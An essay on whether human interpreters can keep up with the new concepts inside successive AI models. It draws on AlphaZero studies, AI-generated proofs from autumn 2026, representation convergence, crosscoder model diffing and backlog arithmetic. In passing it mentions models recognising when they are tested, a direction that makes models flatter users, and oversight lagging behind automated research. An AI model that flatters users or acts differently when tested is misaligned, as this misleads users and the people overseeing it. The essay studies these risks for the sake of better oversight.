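However, a player who memorises an opening from a Go program will score well on both measures, because the moves are new to the human record and the grading program is likely to rate them highly. New moves also came earlier in games, which memorised openings explain at least as well as new concepts do. Improvement in the middle of the game would be a better sign of understanding, because positions there soon stop matching anything a player has memorised.

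The comparison also has no control group, because all professionals could learn from AI at about the same time. Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have improved" human decisions, although a rise after 66 flat years is hard to explain by chance. The study is good evidence that a profession can change its behaviour within a few years, but it doesn't settle Filan's doubt about learning from a program's internals.

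### Mathematics in autumn 2026

In mathematics the machine's output is a written argument, so experts can say which parts they understand. There has also been far more to learn. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026), a complexity theorist, reported the release the next morning in *Open No More* and expected that it would "take a while to process all these results".

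Some of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check establishes whether a theorem is true, even if nobody understands why. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* on 7 October that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

One of the papers proves the unique games conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the proof achieves, and Astra had to combine claims from throughout the paper to answer.

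The proof depends on a new code, a redundant way of writing information that lets a test catch errors by reading only a few places. Specialists already knew the "long code" and the "short code". Moshkovitz wrote that this one was neither, and called it "some alien craziness". The code is close to what Olah predicted for models beyond human level, because it is exact and useful but unfamiliar even to an expert. Moshkovitz suspected that there might be another proof with a more natural code. If so, people could understand why the theorem is true without learning the machine's concept.

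The fastest well-documented case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn however small c is.

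By Wednesday of the same week, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof, choosing simplicity over the best possible bound. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the result. OpenAI also arranged for three leading specialists to verify and study the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had introduced the hypothesis in 1999.

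A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. According to their statement on AI use, quoted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, but the main ideas behind their constructions were their own. A few experts understood the result within days, and readers had an elementary version within about a month.

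Sometimes people digest a result before they publish it. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. It takes time proportional to the network's size and makes no random choices. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. At least three people understood the method by the time the paper appeared, but nobody outside the group can see how long their work took.

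Few results get this much attention. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that researchers had treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The two proofs give different bounds, so experts who want to understand both results may have to read both proofs. Earlier that month, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that open problems were being solved too fast for him to write a post on each one, though he made an exception for this conjecture because it is named after him.

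Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers and related objects, three days before Valiant's conjecture was settled. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted that the Lean code ran to 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line per second during working hours would take more than two years. Much of the code may spell out routine steps, so its length doesn't show how many new ideas it contains. The computer has checked the proof but hasn't identified those ideas.

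People had trouble learning new concepts long before AI. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes how Fortnow, as a new graduate student in 1985, spent many hours checking an early proof of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a result about the limits of simple circuits. Fortnow's adviser then asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. Fortnow came to understand it years later, when writing a proof with Sophie Laplante that took a different approach.

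Fortnow also gave up on fully understanding several famous results and trusted people who had read them. Mathematics works well when only a few people understand each result, and oversight of AI might too, provided that a few people understand each concept that matters. But as AI makes papers easier to produce, mathematicians can no longer be sure that even a paper's own authors understand it. In *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), a group of theory faculty recommend that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before.

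### What made learning fast

The people who learned quickly already knew almost everything related to the new idea. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only people with the most advanced knowledge of chess could learn AlphaZero's concepts. O'Donnell and the others who simplified the October refutation had similar advantages. But Moshkovitz's experience shows that expertise isn't always enough.

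Learners also found out quickly whether they were right. Go players can ask a program to rate any move they are considering. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's answer to each puzzle only after finishing the first set. In mathematics a false step eventually leads to a contradiction, and Lean can catch it sooner.

The people in these cases also shared a notation with the machine. AlphaZero and a grandmaster use the same board and rules, so the grandmaster can follow a plan move by move without having a name for the idea behind it. Even the strange code in the unique games proof is defined in mathematical terms that specialists already know.

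Researchers get much less help with a concept inside a language model, because they have example passages but no definition. The chess puzzles show that examples can partly replace a definition, but the players already knew which features of a board tend to matter. A reader of fifty passages of ordinary text may not know whether to attend to the topic, the grammar, the writer's intentions or something else.

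Familiar concepts may also help people least in understanding the parts of a network that matter most to its performance. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength and whose representations they describe as alien. The lower accuracy shows that known concepts are harder to find in those layers, but not what the network represents there instead.

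Finding the right students is harder too. Interpretability researchers are experts on neural networks, but the concept may belong to protein chemistry or chip design. Some concepts may combine fields that no single person knows well. AI could do some of the teaching, but the student would still start out knowing less about the subject than a chess champion knows about chess.

Feedback is the easiest of these to supply. A researcher can guess whether a new passage will activate a feature and check immediately, thousands of times if necessary. This shows whether the researcher can predict when the feature is active, but not what the model uses it for. A chess player knows that AlphaZero's ideas are worth the effort of learning because its plans win games, whereas a feature may be important to how the model works or may be an artifact of the method that found it.

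Mathematicians also have more freedom than interpreters to use their own ideas. Mazor and Pass could do so in their proof because any correct proof establishes the theorem. An interpreter who explains a model's behaviour with a neater idea than the one the model uses has described the model wrongly, and may predict its behaviour wrongly when the two ideas have different consequences. The quick simplifications of autumn 2026 therefore make interpretation look easier than it is, since some of them may have replaced the machine's concepts instead of helping people learn them.

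Researchers could measure learning speed more directly by adapting the AlphaZero chess study. They could give one group of biologists examples of an unnamed feature from a biology model, give a second group random examples, and test both groups the same day and again a month later. Like the chess study, this would time only the learning. Someone would still have to choose which of the model's many features were worth an expert's time.

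## How much knowledge of one model carries over to the next?

The number of new concepts in each model generation depends on how many carry over from earlier models. Suppose every model uses a million concepts. If 99% carry over from the last generation, people have 10,000 new ones to learn. If 99.9% carry over, they have 1,000. Knowing that most concepts recur is therefore not enough to estimate the workload.

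Carry-over also helps with alien concepts, because people have to learn a concept only once if later models keep using it. A three-year lag matters much less if the concept stays in use for ten years. A feature can also be new to models but familiar to people. For example, a model may be the first to have a feature for a rare disease that doctors already know well.

### Similar features in separate networks

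Training starts from random numbers, so two networks with the same design and data end up with different numbers inside. Yet such networks often develop features that do similar jobs, a pattern that *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls convergent learning and traces to work from 2015. Researchers can test for this with model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small adapter. If the combined network still works, the second network can use the first one's representations.

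Lists of features are worth comparing only if the tools that produce them are consistent. Many researchers thought sparse autoencoders were inconsistent, because a larger one seemed to split a smaller one's features. Garg and colleagues tested this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), using autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features trained on two large models that turn text into lists of numbers. Many of the features in the small autoencoders also appeared in all the larger ones, and autoencoders trained on different text shared the features that were common in both sets of text.

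This is reassuring about the tool, but it compares autoencoders rather than models. Garg and colleagues propose that an autoencoder recovers the most common concepts in its data first, and rare ones only as it gets larger. If they are right, a concept that a new model uses on only a few specialised inputs would be among the last that researchers find.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues made a stronger claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even when one model handles images and another text, because they are all approaching one representation of the world's structure. If that is right, each generation of models should contain less that is new than the one before.

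Much of the evidence comes from comparing which inputs two models represent as similar. Researchers give the models matching inputs, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. For each input, they list the other inputs that each model represents most similarly, then measure how much the two models' lists overlap. Huh and colleagues found that the lists overlapped more for better models. By May 2026, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* was calling the evidence for convergence overwhelming, while noting that there was no consensus on what the models were converging towards.

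In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenged how researchers had measured the similarity between models' representations. Similarity scores can rise with model size even when the representations are no more alike. For example, researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, and larger models tend to have more layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched, and compared the real scores with the scores this produced.

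*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the upward trend in similarity with model size largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs, but remained for measures that compare only near neighbours. Larger models are increasingly similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place inputs overall.

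This correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a best match over many layers can by itself remove a trend, so whether the whole arrangement converges remains open. Agreement about neighbours survives in both accounts, and it is the more useful kind here because a concept is a way of grouping cases.

Agreement between models may still be weak evidence about the world. The philosophical critique *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations. The shuffling test guards against chance agreement, but two models can also agree because they learned from the same web pages.

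*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that their internal representations were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a scale where 1 means identical, so some of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. Gröger and colleagues found this kind of whole-arrangement measure unreliable, so the exact gap deserves little weight. But if the general pattern holds, knowledge of how one model represents a question will carry over better than knowledge of how it reaches an answer.

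All these scores are averages, so, like METR's time horizons, they could miss many new concepts in one specialised field.

### Finding what is new

Model diffing compares the insides of two models to isolate what differs, much as programmers review only the changes between two versions of a program. It would suit incremental concept learning well, because people could study only the additions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how behaviour linked to recognising tests emerged during training.

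The main tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary of features for two models. Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activity of one layer in each. For each piece of text, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds both models' activity from that list, using separate directions for each model:

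activity of model A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

activity of model B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Here a₁ is the direction for feature 1 in model A, and b₁ is its direction in model B. Each sum also has a constant term. If a feature is important in both models, both of its directions are long. If a₁ is almost zero while b₁ is long, feature 1 looks exclusive to model B.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many features that seem exclusive to one model aren't. They compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with the version Google trained further to hold conversations. They counted a feature as exclusive to the chat version if its direction in the original model was at most a fifth as long as its direction in the chat version.

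The original kind of crosscoder is trained with a penalty on the length of every direction it uses, which can make old concepts look new in two ways. If a concept is present but weaker in the original model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The crosscoder can also store one shared concept as two separate entries, one for each model, because the penalty is no higher than for a single shared entry.

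To catch these cases, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly exclusive feature helped rebuild the original model's activity. They also tried a different kind of crosscoder, BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length but limits how many features can be active at once, so storing a concept twice uses up two of those places. The table gives their results for five pairs of models.

| What the further training was for | Exclusive features, original crosscoder | Share of these that were false | Exclusive features, BatchTopK |
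|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (Gemma 2 2B) | 3,176 | 67% | 134 |
| Chat (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2,442 | 50% | 97 |
| Chat (Llama 3.2 1B) | 1,844 | 58% | 17 |
| Medicine (Gemma 2 2B) | 246 | 96% | 0 |
| Reasoning (Qwen 1.5B) | 59 | 98% | 0 |

Each Gemma chat crosscoder had 73,728 features, so the exclusive share fell from 4.3% to 0.2%. For a model with a million concepts, those shares would mean 43,000 new concepts and 1,800, respectively. The lower figure isn't exact. When Minder and colleagues judged features only by how little they helped to rebuild the original model, the same BatchTopK crosscoder had about 300 exclusive features under a strict cut-off and about 2,000 under a moderate one.

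The new features they describe are easy to understand. Some respond to harmful requests, some to false statements by the user, and one to jokes. The last row of the table is also encouraging, because long training on reasoning problems produced no clearly new features in that layer. This is consistent with reasoning models improving largely by applying familiar concepts for longer. However, the model was very small by current standards, and the crosscoder couldn't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model had started to use in new situations.

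Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reach a similar conclusion without a crosscoder. Further training leaves a model with the same neurons, so they could compare each neuron directly before and after training. They found that the training reused functions neurons had already learned.

A new model generation often has a new design, and its neurons then no longer match those of the previous model. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders to compare models with different designs, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. To check that the shared features meant the same thing in both, they took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users and translated it through the crosscoder's dictionary. The translated direction made Qwen flatter users in much the same way.

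Ordinary crosscoders can also make the opposite error and miss features exclusive to one model, because they favour shared features, which help to reconstruct both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one model could use. On artificial data with known answers, this found more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives.

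Researchers who used a crosscoder to compare Qwen with Llama found a feature in Qwen that controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls copyright refusals, a difference they hadn't known to look for. Most features in the reserved part of the crosscoder did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones disappeared when the researchers retrained it from a different random start.

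These results don't measure what share of concepts is new from one model generation to the next. Jiralerspong and Bricken chose the size of the reserved part, 5%, in advance. They also point out that a concept isn't necessarily exclusive to one model just because its representation is, since Llama may contain accurate information about the Party's positions without having a matching direction. They trained their crosscoder on ordinary web pages and chats, where new specialist concepts would rarely appear.

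### Will stronger models keep human concepts?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects a great deal to carry over. Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, predicting how a gas will push on a distant piston requires knowing the gas's temperature and pressure but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are short summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones.

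Leo Gao, by contrast, expects the concepts models use for their own best guesses about the world to move further from human ones as models become more capable, especially beyond human level. In *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023), Gao uses the example of a tree. People sort objects into trees and non-trees by a procedure that a good enough fake can fool. Training a model to predict what people write encourages it to learn that procedure, mistakes included, but gives it much less incentive to learn what is really a tree. The model may use quite different concepts for its own best guesses.

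Gao acknowledged that some abstractions may be universal enough that even an alien set of concepts would include them or translate easily into them, and placed much of the remaining hope in that possibility. A commenter suggested that training on live human feedback would force a model to connect human concepts to reality. Gao replied that the feedback would come from the same people, who could still mistake a papier-mâché tree for a real one.

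The two sides may disagree less about some kinds of concept than others. A commenter on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects noticeable overlap between AI and human concepts when the task is purely to predict the natural world. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes even that, and makes many of the same points as an earlier argument that abstractions depend on the observer.

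Convergence between models only partly supports Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions, because AI models could agree with one another on concepts that no person has. *An Ontology of Representations* traces both this idea and the Platonic hypothesis to the intuition that any capable mind must discover the natural divisions in reality.

More direct evidence comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job that people can recognise. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Results were similar in models with trillions of parameters, so size alone hasn't produced the drop that Olah drew at the end of the graph.

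Cammarata also trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Much of what a bigger model adds may therefore be finer detail within familiar concepts, which people can learn easily.

A bigger model still has more to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost as good. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The study counted neurons, not new concepts, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's finding about what each neuron does.

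Gao's 2023 post had less evidence. Gao mentioned that most neurons in language models looked like gibberish, but called this weak support because better tools might explain them, as they now seem to have done. The best evidence for divergence is AlphaZero, but it learned without human games. Language models start from human writing, which may be why so many of their neurons are readable. If companies rely more on training by trial and error, later models may resemble AlphaZero more. The unexplained 2% to 4% of poles, which is tens of thousands in a model the size of Qwen3-32B, would be a sensible place to look for divergence.

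Wentworth could accept AlphaZero's ideas as natural abstractions that people had missed. If so, people should be able to learn them, as the grandmasters' results suggest. Gao's view, however, allows for useful concepts with no short summary that a person could learn.

### Which models researchers have studied

Knowledge can carry over only from models that somebody has studied. Anthropic went from studying a one-layer model built for research to studying the commercial Claude 3 Sonnet, and later published case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated one of those case studies on Llama 3.1 8B and got similar results (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). The RSS Parrot feed of the Anthropic team's papers also lists a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

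*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined three Claude models, the newest of them Opus 4.6. In November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues) followed up Cammarata's essay with detailed experiments on a newer Qwen model. Two weeks later, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B.

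| Published | Subject of the study | Model and release date | Age of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Circuits in an image classifier | InceptionV1, 2014 | over 5 years |
| May 2023 | OpenAI's automated neuron descriptions | GPT-2, 2019 | 4 years |
| October 2023 | Anthropic's early sparse autoencoders | One-layer research model | – |
| May 2024 | Millions of features | Claude 3 Sonnet, March 2024 | 2 months |
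| March 2025 | Case studies of single answers | Claude 3.5 Haiku, November 2024 | 5 months |
| January 2026 | Circuits made of neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 18 months |
| April 2026 | Emotion concepts | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 6 months |
| May 2026 | Descriptions of activity in words | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 months |
| October 2026 | Neurons with one main job | Qwen3-32B, April 2025 | 18 months |
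| November 2026 | What neurons do in circuits | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | under a year |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's return to neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 28 months |

Anthropic's teams have studied the company's models within about six months of release, and they used the May 2026 method on Opus 4.6 before it came out. Much other work relies on open models, which are often older and smaller. Anthropic released at least ten main models between the release of Llama 3.1 and its own return to neurons, and outsiders can't check whether the findings hold for those. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside knows whether the neuron methods work on the companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

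### What a new design would change

Tools seem to move between current models fairly easily. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which shows words a model's internal activity points towards, such as "spiders" when the question only mentions an animal that spins webs. Researchers must fit the lens to each model separately, but Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page added ten more open models within days of its launch. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* notes that many of the key results from Anthropic's paper also hold in Qwen3.6-27B.

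A change of design can overturn a finding. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. They attributed this to superposition caused by a shortage of neurons, and that conclusion shaped the field for years. Cammarata, who worked on that research, retrained the network with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, which suggests the earlier conclusion came partly from a flaw in the old design.

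This change made interpretation easier, but the next could make it harder. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers of Llama, and that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer adds its output to one running total, so all layers share one space. A design without this shared total might not have such stable neurons. Cammarata found little difference between ordinary transformers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each word. testingthewaters suspects that the methods could fail to transfer to fully recurrent models, which would feed their own internal state back into themselves.

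A change in how models reason could make earlier findings less relevant even if every feature stayed the same. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who knew what a feature did when a model wrote out its steps would have to check whether it does the same when the steps stay internal.

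Crosscoders may also miss differences that emerge over a long answer. Minder and colleagues used their crosscoder to make the original Gemma's activity resemble the chat version's. This closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the activity the crosscoder failed to capture explained at least as much of the difference as its features did.

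## At what pace do human interpreters fall behind?

Simple arithmetic shows what determines how fast interpreters fall behind and which remedies could help, even without measurements of how many new concepts a generation brings or how fast people learn them. The concept counts in the examples are illustrative.

### The backlog

Suppose that each generation brings n concepts that people need and don't yet know. A new generation arrives every T months, and interpreters learn r concepts a month. Concepts that carry over from earlier generations don't count towards n. Interpreters can learn rT concepts before the next generation arrives, so they keep up only if

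n ≤ rT.

Suppose each model generation introduces n = 30 new concepts and interpreters learn r = 5 a month. If a generation arrives every eight months, interpreters learn all 30 concepts in six months and have two months to spare. If one arrives every four months, they learn only 20, and the backlog grows by 10 concepts per generation. After six generations, or two years, the backlog is 60 concepts, which would take 12 months to learn. If people learn concepts in the order they appear, they won't start on the next model's concepts for another year.

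Interpreters fall behind when n/T, the number of needed concepts per month, exceeds r. Frequent releases alone don't cause this. A company whose models bring 15 needed concepts every four months adds 3.75 concepts a month, the same as one whose models bring 30 every eight months, so interpreters who can keep up with one can keep up with the other.

Whether interpreters can keep up therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's speed-up, and METR's estimate of it is uncertain. Suppose the number of new concepts interpreters need starts at 3.75 a month and rises in proportion to the pace of research, which nobody has tested. At METR's low estimate of a 1.3-fold speed-up, they would need 4.9 a month, and those who can learn 5 would still keep up. At its central estimate of 2, they would need 7.5 a month, the same as 30 every four months. At its high estimate of 3, they would need more than 11 a month,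 over twice what they can learn.

If the pace keeps rising, hiring helps only for a while. Suppose n/T doubles every year. A team that learns twice as many concepts as the original team would fall behind only one year later, and a team that learns four times as many would fall behind two years later.

### Concepts that build on one another

Interpreters can also fall behind because some concepts have to be learned in order. A student has to learn limits before derivatives, and derivatives before differential equations. An alien concept may likewise depend on other unfamiliar concepts. Suppose people have to go through a chain of d steps to reach it, and each step takes t months however many people work on it. Even with no backlog, they need dt months in total and finish dt/T generations late.

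With six steps of three months each, the chain takes 18 months. People therefore understand the concept a little over two generations late if a generation arrives every eight months, and four and a half generations late if one arrives every four months. More staff can study more chains in parallel, which raises r, but they can't shorten any single chain.

The delay stays constant only if each chain starts from something people already know. If each generation's concepts build on unfamiliar concepts from the previous one, people can't start the new steps until they finish the old ones. Suppose each generation adds two steps to the chain, which take six months to learn. If a generation lasts eight months, people can keep up. If it lasts four, they fall two months further behind with every generation, and hiring more people doesn't change that.

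Nobody has traced such chains inside a language model, so d and t are even less certain than n and r. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts may have learned some of them in an afternoon because years of chess had already taught them most of the chain. A concept far from anything people know could take much longer to learn, even if it is no more complicated.

### Smooth progress on a human clock

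Hubinger's hope for incremental concept learning relied on a continuous takeoff. Two trends in Lermen (2026), *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, show how little continuity guarantees. The computing power available to AI companies has been doubling about every 7 months. Better algorithms have also been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months. Multiplying physical computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms gives "effective compute". Its doubling time τ follows from adding the two growth rates:

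1/τ = 1/7 + 1/8, so τ ≈ 3.7 months.

Effective compute grows smoothly, but it will have doubled almost five times, to nearly 30 times its present level, by the time someone who starts an 18-month chain today finishes.

For interpreters, a takeoff is therefore gradual only if models change little in the time it takes to learn a concept. The same takeoff can be gradual for someone who learns a concept in a week and abrupt for someone who needs a year and a half. The advantage of small steps is that interpreters can see the backlog growing and warn people before it becomes unmanageable.

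Automated research could steepen the curve without breaking it. Lermen lets C stand for AI's ability to do AI research and assumes that this ability improves in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC, which gives C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ.

C₀ is the starting level and k sets the speed of growth. The equation gives a smooth exponential, but Lermen warns that systems could go from human level to far beyond it so quickly that people would have little time to study one and apply the lessons to the next. The equation also assumes that automated research overcomes its bottlenecks. Lermen acknowledges that others expect those bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth.

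*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* discusses similar bottlenecks and concludes that none of them is decisive. It suggests that software progress might become about ten times as fast once AI can fully automate AI research, and it attributes roughly half of recent AI progress to software. If the other half, from computing power, continued at its old pace, total progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Interpreters who previously needed 3.75 new concepts a month would then need about 21.

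### Help from AI

AI could also speed up the interpreters. How much this helps depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which states that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of an interpreter's work tenfold. That 80% shrinks to 8% of the original time and the other 20% takes as long as before, so the job takes 28% of the original time and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the speed-up to a factor of 5.

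The results in the table depend heavily on the share left to people. The last column uses the earlier example, in which each generation requires 30 concepts and interpreters learn 5 a month without help.

| Share of the work that AI makes ten times as fast | Speed-up of the whole job | Limit if AI were instant | Shortest time between generations that interpreters could keep up with |
|---|---|---|---|
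| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 3.3 months |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 1.7 months |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times | 0.9 months |

In all three rows, the team that was falling behind at four months per generation can keep up. But further improvements in AI help less and less unless AI also takes over more of the remaining work, part of which is a person learning the concept.

Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can speed up AI development, since people still choose the research directions. Interpreters could fall behind because people's share of the work may shrink faster in development than in interpretation. If AI could eventually do 95% of the work of building models but only 80% of the work of interpreting them, development could become at most 20 times faster and interpretation at most 5 times faster. At those limits, interpreters who had only just kept up before would learn a quarter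 of what they needed to.

Lermen expects this kind of imbalance because capability research has benchmarks that an automated researcher can optimise for, while alignment research mostly lacks them. Interpretability has a few, such as one for sparse autoencoders, but a good score on them doesn't mean that anyone has understood a concept.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows that AI can also move quickly on a safety problem when progress can be scored. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote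 the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Writing a scoring rule for human understanding would be much harder.

### Anthropic's code reviewers

Software engineers have already run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human code review became a new bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. The company now also has an AI reviewer read proposed changes. When it checked past incidents on claude.ai, it found that the AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before release.

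Code review is probably easier than interpreting a model, because reviewers already know the programming language and can ask for a confusing change to be rewritten. Interpreters have to work with the concepts a finished model already uses, however complex.

If a company requires review before it uses new code, a queue of unread changes slows the company down. A backlog of unlearned concepts doesn't, because the company can release a model that people don't understand and start on the next one. The gap in understanding can therefore keep growing until a company or a government decides to act on it.

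### How much there would be to read

Lermen estimated how much output people would have to supervise if AI did the research. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one, they would produce about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read about 10⁸ words a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read.

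A summary short enough for the thousand readers would have one word for every 10,000 words the agents wrote, or about 40 minutes of reading. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing power, by September 2030 the summary would have one word for every million or so, or 67 hours of reading.

The exact inputs don't matter much, because the gap would still be a thousandfold if each agent wrote at a tenth of that speed. But the estimate counts text, and most of the text might be repeated attempts, routine code and logs with few new concepts. People also supervise organisations without reading everything their staff write. So the estimate is good evidence that people couldn't read all the research, but weak evidence about how many concepts they would have to learn from it.

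### How far to trust the arithmetic

How people count concepts matters less than it seems. One person might count "car" as a single concept and another might count fifty kinds of car. If people divide every concept into ten, n rises from 30 to 300 and r from 5 to 50, but each generation still brings six months of study. Researchers could therefore measure the months of study each generation requires, n/r, and compare them with T.

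The average can hide a serious problem, though. Interpreters might learn 29 of a generation's concepts in a few weeks and need three years for the last one. On average they would seem to be keeping up, while lagging many generations behind on a concept that might matter more than all the others. Gao's view also allows for useful concepts that people can never learn, and no value of r would be high enough for those.

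The learning rate r probably won't stay constant either. It could rise as people get better tools and as each concept they learn makes related ones easier to learn. In the four-month example, suppose r rises by 10% with each generation. The backlog peaks at about 28 concepts after the fifth generation and then starts to shrink. But if generations also arrive 10% more often each time, the two changes cancel out, and the backlog keeps growing by 10 concepts per generation.

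Interpreters could also slow down. Olah expected later abstractions to take more and more effort to understand. Lermen adds that, as earlier research on automation found, people watching a competent automated process tend to stop checking it carefully after the first few rounds look fine. Interpreters may therefore slow down because they trust the system, well before its concepts become too hard for them.

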